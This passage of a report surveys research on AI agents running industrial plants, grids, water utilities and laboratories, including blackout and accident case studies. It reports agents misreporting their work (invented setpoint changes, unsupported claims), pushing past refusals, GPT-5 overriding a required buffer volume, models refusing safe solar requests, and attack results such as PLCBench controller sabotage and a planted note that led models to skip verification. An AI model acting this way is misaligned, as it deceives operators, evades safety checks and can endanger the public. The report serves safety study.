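Of the 12 successful runs, the eight humidity runs reached the target band within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and the four temperature runs took about an hour. In both unsuccessful runs, the chamber was unusually warm at the start, after other people's experiments. The agent issued no command for three hours in one run, and the researchers' software stopped the other after 41 minutes, so neither run shows whether the target was achievable.

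The chilled-water setpoint and the limit on cumulative change accounted for 20 of the safety layer's 25 refusals, out of 61 commands.

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Chilled-water setpoint, not permitted in that run | 11 |
| Setpoint of the rotor that dries the air, not permitted | 3 |
| Fan setpoint, not permitted | 1 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Single step too large | 1 |

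The 11 attempts to change the chilled water followed advice in the plant's own documentation, which the agents could access, to adjust the chilled water together with the supply air. Joo and Kim conclude that an agent tries to change every setpoint that its knowledge connects to its goal. If they are right, giving an agent better information about a plant could make it try to change more of the equipment, which is a reason to set its permissions separately from its knowledge.

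In the temperature task, the limit on cumulative change kept the agents from fully reaching the goal. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, and the layer allowed a total change of 3 °C. The agents could therefore warm the chamber by about 0.5 °C, enough to enter the target band, which began at 0.3 °C, but not to reach the full 0.6 °C. After reaching the limit, one agent kept requesting changes instead of reporting, as a good operator would have, that the last tenth of a degree was out of reach. The software ended the run after five refusals in a row.

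The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the plant. Besides inventing setpoint changes, the agents made factual claims that the data available to them at the time did not support. The share of unsupported claims per run was 24% to 68% with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and 4% to 19% with gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data in every turn. gpt-5.6-sol was also one of the two judges that scored the claims, but the other judge's scores were very similar.

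Many of the unsupported claims came from turns when the agent had not checked the plant. In the run with five invented changes, the agent twice saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant. It seemed to help to include the current readings in every prompt and to ask again when the agent answered without using a tool. The share of unsupported claims was 31% to 38% in the two runs with these measures, compared with 47% to 59% in similar runs without them, although the two runs were also shorter.

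The trial is good evidence that a fixed layer can contain an agent's mistakes, because every setpoint change went through that layer. It is weaker evidence about the mistakes themselves, because the researchers chose goals the plant could more or less reach, and a bad setpoint inside the permitted range would only have made a chamber uncomfortable.

### Right diagnosis, wrong action

An agent that understands a plant may still choose an unsafe action. It might correctly identify a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommend a response that breaks a procedure, relies on a suspect measurement or comes too late. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) therefore proposes scoring the diagnosis and the action separately. An action that fails any safety check gets no overall score, however good the diagnosis was. When the evidence is poor, waiting, checking or calling for help counts as a correct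 answer.

The same action can also pass or fail depending on the agent's authority. ADMITBench distinguishes agents that only advise, agents that propose actions for a person to approve, and agents that act alone within a fixed range. An agent can lose authority during an emergency, for example because a sensor has become unreliable, but it can't gain authority by arguing that the situation demands it. This rule makes sense for real plants too, since an agent that is wrong about an emergency will also be wrong about needing more authority.

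### What agents can do with a harmful goal

The Korean agents had a harmless goal, but *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents network access to commercial controllers and told them to cause harm. The controllers were real ones from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, but they ran simulated processes: a single tank, a heating process, a heated mixing tank and a set of four linked tanks.

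Five models each tried all 16 combinations of controller and process three times, for a total of 240 episodes. Each agent received a description of the process and a harmful target, such as an overfull tank, and had up to 100 actions or one hour. It had to work out how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. The researchers counted an episode as a sustained physical impact only if the simulated process stayed in the harmful state for 30 seconds. They judged this from their own record of the process and ignored the agent's account.

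| Stage | Episodes that reached it |
|---|---|
| Found the controller's communication service | 191 |
| Read valid data | 142 |
| Wrote a value that the controller accepted | 141 |
| Wrote a value that affects the process | 137 |
| Kept the process in an abnormal state for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Kept the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

The agents succeeded in 75 of 240 episodes, or 31%. In 98 episodes, they stopped before reading any valid data, mostly on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. In another 62, they changed a relevant value but could not bring the process to the harmful state and keep it there. In the remaining five, they read valid data but did not change a relevant value. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 episodes, while the other four models succeeded in between 5 and 15 each.

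When a plant deliberately connects an agent, the operator supplies a working connection, so the agent doesn't have to establish communication itself. The more relevant success rate is therefore the one for agents that had already changed a relevant value, which was 75 of 137, or 55%. The researchers also ran the processes on a software controller with one common communication method. The agent changed a relevant value in all 60 of those episodes and succeeded in 30. About half is a reasonable first guess for the success rate of a connected agent that has started to follow a harmful instruction planted in an email or a manual, at least in a plant as lightly protected as these.

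Better information made the agents more successful. In a comparison of 90 matched pairs of episodes, the researchers gave one group extra measurements, the state of the control loops and summaries of recent changes. Among agents that had changed a relevant value, success rose from 44% to 64%. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping detailed monitoring data separate from permission to change values. That works for an agent that only looks for faults, which can have all the data without any control. An agent that runs part of the process needs both, so its operators have to limit what it can change.

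The benchmark also shows a weakness in limits on single values. In the mixing tank, a high level triggered a recovery routine that adjusted the inlet and the drain but left the heater unchanged, so agents could keep the tank both too full and too hot. In the single tank, the harmful state began at a level of 85%, but the recovery routine did not start until 90%. A safety layer that checks each setpoint against its own range could miss both problems. The Korean trial did not test for this because each run allowed only one setpoint.

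These results show what access makes possible, but not how often an agent with an ordinary task would cause harm. No equipment could break, and no operators were present to intervene. The protection logic was part of the controllers' own programs, whereas a real plant with serious hazards would have a separate safety system.

### Does an agent know enough to do damage?

Human attackers have often failed because they did not understand the process. Sending a command to a controller is easy, but learning which command will wreck a compressor takes years in the industry. Help Net Security gives the example of ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water plants. A bug made it delete itself before it did anything, and its developers had never finished the code meant to tamper with the water treatment.

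AI could remove this protection. In an attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, an intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude pointed out an industrial gateway on the network and explained its importance. The attempt to break into it failed. Recognising a gateway on a network map takes much less knowledge than damaging the pumps behind it, so this case is weaker evidence than Help Net Security suggests that models now supply the missing expertise. PLCBench is stronger evidence, because its agents discovered by experiment which values affected the process.

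A plant owner's agent starts with access and knowledge that most attackers lack. Joo and Kim, for example, gave their agent about 45,000 characters of text on the sensors, limits and connections of a single plant. Such an agent normally has no harmful goal, so the main risks are mistakes, workarounds and planted instructions.

Two security companies published more alarming results in October 2026. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, moved physical equipment, and in one case got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

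The other company, Frenos, tested only planning. *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that ten models made 2,520 attempts to construct a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in 18% to 32%. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check the comparison or explain the gap.

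Both companies sell security services for industrial sites (Booz Allen's are described in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*), so frightening results are good for their business. But the Booz Allen result is consistent with PLCBench, where the best model succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process. Sabin also notes that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected network traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt production. A well-meaning agent could also interrupt production by exploring a control network.

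Agents can also cause harm when they are attacked. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) put teams of agents in charge of a simulated nuclear control room. Hostile messages led the agents to lose a critical safety function in roughly a tenth of sessions.

### When the instruments are wrong

Both operators and agents depend on instruments, which can fail by giving wrong readings that look normal. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit and pumped liquid into a tall tower for over three hours without letting any out. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the level reading was about 8 feet and slowly falling when the liquid had reached 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid overflowed and ignited, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

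The level reading alone would have misled an agent too. But an agent that also compared the flow into the tower with the flow out would have found that three hours' worth of liquid had gone in and not come out. Software is good at making this comparison continuously, and the operators' screens at Texas City did not make it easy. This is a reason to let agents read plant data, even where it would be too dangerous to let them change anything.

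Comparing readings helps much less if someone has falsified them consistently. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, changed the speed of uranium centrifuges in Iran while showing operators recordings of normal readings. In 2026, according to Help Net Security, intruders whom US agencies believe to be linked to Iran altered the data on operators' screens at American water and energy sites. To detect this, a person or an agent needs a measurement from outside the affected network, such as a gauge on the tank that somebody reads in person.

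A simulation can be wrong in the same way. Researchers recently uncovered a sabotage program from 2005 that corrupted the results of engineering simulations, and the engineers who used them saw no sign of a problem. A plant that simulates an agent's commands before approving them therefore has to protect the simulation as carefully as the controls.

### Do independent shutdown systems make plants safer than they look?

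Process engineers can reasonably answer much of this evidence by pointing to a plant's separate safety systems. If an agent drives the pressure too high, a safety instrumented system, which takes no commands from the agent, will use its own sensor and valve to shut the process down. Many vessels also have a mechanical relief valve that needs no computer. PLCBench had no separate safety system, so its success rates probably overstate how often an agent would succeed in a well-protected plant.

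A safety function can protect the plant from an agent's actions if it covers the hazard, works, and is out of the agent's reach. Each of these conditions can fail. At the Buncefield fuel depot, for example, the independent switch did not work. A shutdown function that shares a sensor with the normal controls is hardly independent, because one stuck gauge disables both.

A plant's safety system can itself be attacked, as happened at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017. Attackers used malicious software called Triton to get into the safety controllers and began to reprogram them. The controllers had a physical key switch that prevents reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allows changes. The attackers made a mistake that caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down as designed, so nobody was hurt. If a plant's safety controllers accept changes over the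 network, the plant is relying on every agent on that network to leave them alone.

The safety functions also don't cover every kind of damage. Engineers design these functions mainly to protect people and the environment, so a compressor or a batch of product may have much weaker protection. The functions may also not cover dangerous combinations of individually acceptable values, like those in PLCBench, if nobody thought of them when the plant was built.

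Finally, shutdowns carry their own risks. Operators have to restart the plant after each one, and restarting is among the more dangerous operations at a plant, as Texas City showed. An agent that causes frequent shutdowns is therefore dangerous even if the safety system works every time. Shutting down a power station to protect it also removes electricity from the grid, which can cause problems for everyone connected to the grid.

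## How do mistakes spread through power and water networks?

The generators on a power grid all feed the same network and must turn in step, so when one power station shuts down, others have to make up for its output within seconds. A factory, by contrast, can usually stop without affecting the one next door. One grid covers most of continental Europe, and another the eastern two-thirds of the United States and much of Canada. An AI agent's mistake at one substation could therefore cut off power to people hundreds of kilometres away. Mistakes spread more slowly through water networks, at the speed of the water.

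### The timescales of a power grid

Grids store little electricity, so generation has to match demand at every moment. If generation falls short, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal value, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. Large deviations can damage turbines, so automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers when the frequency gets too low, which is called load shedding. Sudden changes in demand also upset the balance, so an agent that controlled many large buildings could disrupt the grid too.

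| Timescale | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fractions of a second | Protective relays detect a fault and disconnect the line or generator |
| Seconds | Generators adjust their output automatically to steady the frequency, and load shedding starts if that isn't enough |
| Minutes | Operators redispatch, which means telling some power stations to generate more and others less |
| A few hours | An idle gas power station starts up |
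| Hours or days | Operators restart the grid after a blackout |
| Months or years | A manufacturer builds and delivers a replacement for a large transformer |

Relays act before anyone could read an alarm, so operators protect the grid mainly by preparing for failures in advance. Their basic rule, the N-1 criterion, is that the grid must be able to lose its most important line or generator at any time without overloading the rest. After a failure, the rule applies again to the remaining grid. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout, operators at that time had at most 30 minutes to make the grid secure again.

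### How one outage overloads the next line

Electric current divides among all the available paths, and more of it takes the paths with less resistance. Without expensive equipment, nobody can direct it along a chosen line the way a valve directs water through a pipe. When a line disconnects, its share of the current immediately moves to the other lines.

Suppose three identical lines supply a city that uses 1,800 megawatts (MW), and each line can safely carry 800 MW.

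1. With all three lines working, each carries 600 MW.
2. One line fails, and the other two now carry 900 MW each, which is 100 MW too much.
3. The overloaded lines heat up, and the metal expands, so they sag towards the ground.
4. One of them touches a tree, and a relay disconnects it.
5. The last line now carries 1,800 MW, more than twice its limit, until its relay disconnects it too.

Under the N-1 criterion, operators would have brought no more than 1,600 MW over these lines and generated the other 200 MW inside the city. Losing one line would then leave 800 MW on each of the other two. Losing a second would put all 1,600 MW on the third, so after the first loss operators would have up to 30 minutes to halve the flow by starting power stations in the city or disconnecting customers.

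The danger of a switching command depends on the state of the grid. If an agent opens one of the three lines that supply a city for maintenance, it does no harm as long as the other two are working and the flow is low enough for them to carry. If one of those two is already out, the same command could black out the city. The agent can close the line again within seconds, but this won't restore power if the power stations have already shut down.

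### North America, 2003: two hours without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped working almost two hours earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The regional coordinator's software for testing the grid against possible failures stops giving reliable results |
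| 13:31 | A 597 MW generating unit near Cleveland shuts down |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company phones about a line that tripped and reconnected, but FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:54 | The backup computer for the alarms fails |
| 15:05 | A major line sags into a tree and disconnects |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more major lines disconnect |
| 16:06 | A fourth line disconnects, and the failures spread across the region within minutes |

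For over an hour, nobody in FirstEnergy's control room realised that the alarms had failed, although the computer had automatically paged the company's IT staff, who were working on the problem. There was no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself. When other companies reported trouble, the operators compared the reports with their own outdated information and discounted them.

The regional coordinator, which was meant to monitor FirstEnergy and its neighbours, could not fill the gap. An analyst had fixed its testing software by 13:07 but forgot to switch the automatic updates back on before going to lunch. It wasn't fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread.

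A person could have prevented this blackout. After the generating unit shut down, FirstEnergy did not check what another failure would do, and from 15:05 its grid no longer met the N-1 criterion. The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's demand at the time, could have averted the wider collapse if done before the fourth line failed. But deliberately cutting off hundreds of thousands of people is a hard decision, especially for an operator whose screens show nothing wrong. The Task Force recommended protecting operators who disconnect demand under approved guidelines from legal liability and retaliation.

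After 16:06, the failures spread too fast for anyone to decide anything. The permitted 30 minutes would have been too long even after the first line failed, because the second failed 27 minutes later.

In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, the body that sets North American reliability standards, attributes the blackout to the decisions of the people and companies responsible, rather than to a failed alarm or a tree touching a line, which they could have prevented. Likewise, if an agent opens the wrong line, the cause includes the decision to give it control of that line without an independent check.

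As at Texas City, an agent with read-only access to data might have helped. FirstEnergy's computers mostly kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms failed, but the operators would have had to search through many screens to find the important ones. Software that read the measurements directly could have noticed that power lines were out of service and that no alarms had sounded. But an agent that read only the alarm log would have been as badly informed as the operators.

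### Spain and Portugal, 2025: 27 seconds

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was the most severe in Europe for over 20 years. The cause was high voltage rather than overloaded lines. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind.

The voltage on a grid depends largely on *reactive power*, the energy that moves back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power.

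Half an hour before the Iberian blackout, power and voltage began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators used standard measures to calm these oscillations. They reconnected ten high-voltage lines and cut exports to France. They also disconnected some shunt reactors, because the swings had pulled the voltage down. The engineer Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that the measures calmed the oscillations but also raised the voltage, because each line now carried less power and so absorbed less reactive power.

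| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First oscillation, mainly in Spain and Portugal |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second oscillation, across continental Europe |
| 12:22 | The voltage begins to rise, and operators start reconnecting reactors |
| 12:32:00 | The voltage begins a faster rise |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
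| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The ordinary power lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Each loss of generation caused the next. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. When a plant disconnected to protect itself from high voltage, it stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained. The equipment near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When it disconnected, the local voltage rose from under 418 to 424 kilovolts, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by Spain's grid operator, REE.

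The automatic defences made this worse. As generators disconnected, the frequency fell, so load shedding cut off customers to restore the balance. This also reduced the flow on the lines, which raised the voltage again. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the expert panel found that load shedding had worked as designed. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, not for a wave of disconnections caused by high voltage.

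Nobody could have stopped the collapse after the first disconnection at 12:32:57, because only 27 seconds remained and 834 MW disconnected in one span of 650 milliseconds.

The operators had a better chance in the ten minutes before, when the voltage was rising but still within its limits. About 58% of the shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch reactors by hand and didn't have time to connect the rest. They had also asked a gas power station in southern Spain to start up to help control the voltage, but it needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed long before then.

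The best opportunity to prevent the collapse came even earlier, when REE chose which power stations would run that day. Only ten conventional stations were continuously adjusting the voltage, and few of them were in the south, where the trouble began. The panel's simulations showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the collapse.

The parties disagree about who was to blame. REE lists 18 failures, many of them by other companies, such as plants that disconnected while the voltage was still within the permitted range. ENTSO-E's panel confirms that many plants had unsuitable settings and that some conventional stations controlled the voltage poorly. The panel also cites the manual reactors and Spain's unusually high voltage limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little or no margin before plants disconnected. The panel's account deserves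 more weight because experts from two unaffected countries led the panel, while REE was defending its own conduct. In April 2026, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both REE and several power companies.

A language model that took ten seconds over each decision could have made only one or two between the first disconnection and the second. A simple automatic switch that connects a reactor when the voltage gets too high would have been faster and easier to test, and the panel recommends such switches. An agent told to calm the oscillations would probably have followed the same procedure as the operators, with the same side effect. Each step the operators took was a sensible response to the immediate problem, and they could have reversed any of them for several minutes afterwards.

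Another problem was that REE cannot observe some small generators, including rooftop solar panels. Shortly after the second oscillation, demand on the main grid rose by about 845 MW more than expected, and REE attributes nearly 700 MW of this to those generators. An agent in REE's control room would not have been able to observe them either.

### Restarting a grid and replacing its equipment

Restarting a grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity to start. Operators begin with black-start generators, which can start on their own, and use them to power a small area called an island. They then add power stations and customers in small steps, keeping supply and demand balanced, and join the islands together. They can also bring in electricity from a neighbouring country whose grid is still working.

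Spain used both methods after the 2025 blackout. Several attempts to build islands failed, including those in Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore those regions from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was fully working again after about 12 hours and Spain's after about 16. After the 2003 blackout, parts of the United States waited four days for power.

An agent might be unavailable when operators need it to restart the grid. The 2025 blackout disrupted telecommunications across much of Spain and Portugal, and some power companies lost their voice communications. The panel recommends that grid operators and key power stations have at least 24 hours of communications that don't depend on public networks. An agent that runs in a distant data centre would need the same protection, and operators would still have to practise restarting the grid without it.

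These recoveries took hours or days rather than years because the relays had disconnected most of the equipment before it was damaged. Large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, are the hardest part to replace. Manufacturers build most of them to order, they can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and in recent years buyers have often waited two years or more. An agent that wrongly opens a line might cause a day-long blackout, but one that can change relay settings could remove the protection that keeps a blackout from lasting much longer. Access to those settings therefore belongs with the safety functions that agents should not control.

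### Water: more time, but no recall

Water is much easier to store than electricity. Suppose a town uses 3,000 cubic metres a day and its water tower holds 1,500. If an agent switches off the pumps by mistake, the taps will run for about 12 hours at average demand. An operator who notices after six hours can restart the pumps before any customer loses water.

Storage also helps when the power fails, but only until the tanks are empty. The 2003 blackout stopped Cleveland's water pumps, and the city told residents to boil their water.

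Operators can close valves or flush pipes when water is contaminated, but they can't recall water that people have already drunk. The time water takes to travel from the treatment works to the taps helps only if somebody detects the contamination before the water arrives.

On or soon after 12 May 2000, heavy rain washed bacteria from cattle manure into one of the wells that supplied Walkerton, a Canadian town of about 4,800 people. The utility was adding too little chlorine to kill them. Its staff were supposed to measure the remaining chlorine every day, which would have revealed the problem, but they often skipped the measurement and wrote invented figures in the log. On 17 May, a laboratory told the utility that the water was contaminated. The manager kept this from local health officials and assured them that the water was safe. On 21 May, the officials told residents to boil their water.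 Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill.

The public inquiry, led by the judge Dennis O'Connor, found that continuous monitors for chlorine and cloudiness at the well would have prevented the outbreak. The well had none, and the town's operators lacked the training to understand why it needed them. Many small utilities have similar problems, and a handful of staff run everything from the pumps to the billing.

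A small utility might gain more from an agent than a large one, because it has fewer people to watch its instruments. An agent that read a chlorine monitor and alerted both the utility and the health officials could have warned Walkerton several days earlier. But a small utility also has fewer people to notice an agent's mistakes so, as in a plant, the agent shouldn't keep the only log, and a separate monitor should shut the well automatically when the chlorine is too low.

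### Advising operators and switching equipment

Agents for power grids exist mostly in research. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) compares five earlier systems built on language models. One, ChatGrid, only answers questions and displays the grid. The other four can also carry out actions, such as changing how much each power station generates. None of the four is reported to run a fixed check of an action's physical consequences before it takes effect. However, according to *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), agents in this field mainly run studies with simulation software and are only now moving towards recommendations for operators. Actions in these studies change only a simulated grid.

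Engineers have more time to catch an agent's mistake when it only gives advice than when it operates switches itself. They have hours to test a proposed schedule of power stations for the next day, whereas power flows change immediately when an agent disconnects a line. The schedule is tested against the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single component.

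An agent that only gives advice can still contribute to a blackout. The shortage of voltage control in southern Spain resulted partly from decisions about which power stations would run. An agent could do serious damage by recommending a cheaper schedule with too little voltage control if the engineers who reviewed it checked only the flows on the lines. The schedule would look normal to them until something else went wrong.

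PowerAgentBench, a benchmark released in two parts in 2026, tests the advisory work by having agents study a grid in steady operation and its response to disturbances. According to Xia, it scores the agents' findings, and the evidence for them, with an evaluator hidden from the agents. The steady-state part varies the conditions on the grid but never gives the agents false data. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can analyse a grid from correct data, but much weaker evidence that it should control one.

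### Checking each command against a model of the grid

Several researchers propose that separate software calculate the effects of a grid agent's command before releasing it, as Vyas and colleagues propose for plants. In Rafy's version, the agent can submit a command to change a generator's output, open a line or disconnect some customers, or it can do nothing. The software calculates the new flow on every line and rejects the command if it would cut off part of the grid, push a line or generator past its limit, or leave too many customers without power. A rejected command goes to a person, along with the reason.

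Rafy tested this on a standard model grid with 14 connection points and 20 lines. The commands came from a random generator that Rafy had set to choose unsafe ones most of the time, so the results don't measure how often a language model would choose them. In 500 trials representing an agent under attack, the generator proposed 421 unsafe commands.

| Protection | Unsafe commands released, out of 421 |
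|---|---|
| None | 421 |
| Checking that the command has a valid format | 421 |
| Filtering out suspicious text | 210 |
| Calculating the effect on the grid | 0 |

The result of zero unsafe commands released is less impressive than it looks, because Rafy used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe and to block them. A more realistic test gave the software line capacities that were too high. It released 10% of the unsafe commands when the real capacities were 5% lower than the figures it was given, and 30% when they were 20% lower.

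The 2003 blackout shows how such an error can arise. The first line that touched a tree was carrying less than half its rated limit. The trees had grown too tall, so the line's real limit was far below the recorded one. The flow would have passed a check against the records.

Rafy's model also leaves out voltage and reactive power. It would have rated the Spanish operators' measures against the oscillations as an improvement because they reduced the load on the lines. The software checks one command at a time, so it could miss a series of commands that are each safe but dangerous together. Checks of this kind can also approve an unsafe command if they rely on false readings.

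A fixed check is still valuable because agents don't always check their own work. Xia gave three Claude models a simulated local grid with 26 solar installations and asked them to decide whether some could export more power without raising the voltage too far. The models could compare the grid's reported state with readings from separate meters, and did so in 89% to 100% of cases. When some of the reported data were false, they usually noticed the disagreement and held back. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests pushed the voltage over its limit.

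Then Xia added a note to the data stating that verification wasn't required. Claude Haiku 5.5 approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a single meter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading 12 meters, all in the wrong places. Claude Opus 5.5 approved none. The models were also too cautious with safe requests, allowing only 68% to 76% of the extra solar power, while a simple program combined with Xia's automatic check allowed 96%.

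In a further test, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet that check as an optional tool, and they used it in 93% and 100% of cases. Making it compulsory did not reduce their mistakes, because nearly all of them were commands that the check had wrongly approved. Most of these came from errors in the utility's records of how the solar installations were connected. But for a simple program that never used the check voluntarily, making it compulsory prevented all 72 violations, though it also blocked every safe request. A compulsory check therefore protects the grid from an agent that skips checking, but not from unsafe commands that the check approves.

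The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) introduces Stormbreaker, a testbed the department developed with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology. The July announcement gives no results but describes two kinds of test.

In *configuration transfer*, testers change one part of the set-up, such as the agent's instructions or tools, and measure the effect. A model that gives good advice with one set of tools may behave differently when it is also given a tool that disconnects power lines. In *limit discovery*, testers make a task harder until the agent fails. For a grid agent, they could add one outage after another and record when its advice becomes unsafe. Both the 2003 and the 2025 blackouts involved several failures in a row, so an agent that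 can handle only the single failure covered by the N-1 criterion would be of little help in the most serious emergencies.

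## What are the risks of letting an agent run a laboratory?

Most laboratories handle far smaller quantities of material than a factory or water utility, so an accident in one usually hurts fewer people. But a laboratory can also make things that spread, such as infectious material, and nobody could recall them once they left the building. An agent that runs experiments could contribute to either kind of harm, and different safeguards apply to each.

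### From protocol to results

A protocol is the written plan for an experiment, listing what to mix, in what amounts, how long to wait and what to measure. In an automated laboratory, software translates the protocol into machine instructions, robots carry them out and instruments record the results. A cloud laboratory sells this service to customers who may never visit.

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes the process from the customer's side. The customer opens an account with personal details, an affiliation and a means of payment, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The materials come from the provider's stocks or arrive by post. While the robots work, the customer can often watch the data come in and change the experiment. The customer then downloads the results, and the provider sometimes ships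 back what the experiment produced.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes one such laboratory, which the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks runs in Boston. Each instrument, such as a liquid dispenser or an incubator, sits on its own cart. Robotic arms load the instruments, a track carries samples between carts, and scheduling software runs many experiments on the same equipment at once.

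In a self-driving laboratory, a program uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one. Agents can work at almost any stage. In AutoDNA, the system described in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025), one agent searches the literature, another plans the procedure, a third checks which reagents are available, a fourth writes the code for the instruments, and a fifth runs the experiment and checks the results.

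The risk depends on which stage of the work the agent handles. An agent that picks amounts from a fixed list of ingredients poses much the same risk as one that changes setpoints within limits. An agent that writes instrument code is closer to one that changes control logic, because it can make the machines do things nobody planned for.

### What agents have done so far

Language models first ran parts of real experiments in 2023. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes how Coscientist combined GPT-4 with document search, code execution, and laboratory automation. Another early system, ChemCrow, gave a model 18 chemistry tools and carried out a few syntheses within a workflow that experts had designed.

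The largest well-documented deployment so far is at Ginkgo, which published the results with OpenAI in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a standard fluorescent protein more cheaply through cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. Over six rounds and six months, the laboratory ran 480 plates designed by GPT-5, each with 384 tiny wells, and tested 29,527 different mixtures. The cost fell from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422.

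Ginkgo's staff did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. They wrote all the instrument protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and changed several stock solutions after early results were too variable. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access and a paper describing the previous record. But the staff had also just improved the DNA and the cell extract, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed.

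GPT-5's designs had to pass a fixed check of the permitted reagents, volumes, plate layout and control samples before they reached the robots. Smith and colleagues had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as they needed, because some failed. Two flawed designs passed, and the researchers discovered the flaws only after running the designs. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required volume of a buffer to add more of other ingredients, and the wells received too much liquid. In the other, its code divided by a million instead of a thousand, and every well ended up with only two sugars in it.

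Only two of the 480 plates had fundamental flaws, which is a good record, and neither mistake did more than waste some materials. The first is still worrying because the agent was working around a limit that the check had failed to enforce. Ginkgo has since added that limit to the check. The count also leaves out subtler mistakes, which would probably have looked like ordinary mixtures that didn't work very well.

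An agent can also draw wrong conclusions. Researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, reported a series of new compounds, but in January 2026 they corrected their claims about which materials were new and which syntheses had succeeded. Such errors can spread to other laboratories, though scientists can correct them afterwards.

### Accidents inside, and harm that leaves

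Local accidents resemble those at a small chemical plant, and include fires, toxic releases and ruined equipment. Small quantities limit the damage. The reactions on a full Ginkgo plate, for example, totalled less than 8 millilitres of liquid. Some of the agents in Anthropic's data appeared to handle larger amounts of reactive chemicals, which leaves less room for error.

Keeping quantities small does not protect against infectious material, because it can multiply. If a sample escaped, the harm would depend on how it spread rather than on how much the robot had made.

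| | Accident inside the laboratory | Dangerous material that leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Staff can replace equipment and clean up, but not undo injuries | Possibly none |
| Time to harm | Seconds to hours | Possibly long after the experiment has ended |
| Monitorability | Sensors and people nearby can detect most of it | The purpose may show only in the whole experiment |
| Reach | People in or near the building | Potentially very many people |

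Information can do harm outside the laboratory too. Brockmann and colleagues note that export controls can cover data and technical assistance as well as physical goods. An agent could email a dangerous result to the wrong person without any sample leaving the laboratory, and nobody could get the result back.

An agent with no harmful goal of its own could still cause this if its user had one, or if the agent followed an instruction planted in something it read. GPT-5 read papers on the internet from the fourth round on.

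### Knowing that something is dangerous, and doing it anyway

A careful human technician refuses to mix two incompatible liquids, whoever asks. Researchers have tested whether models would do the same.

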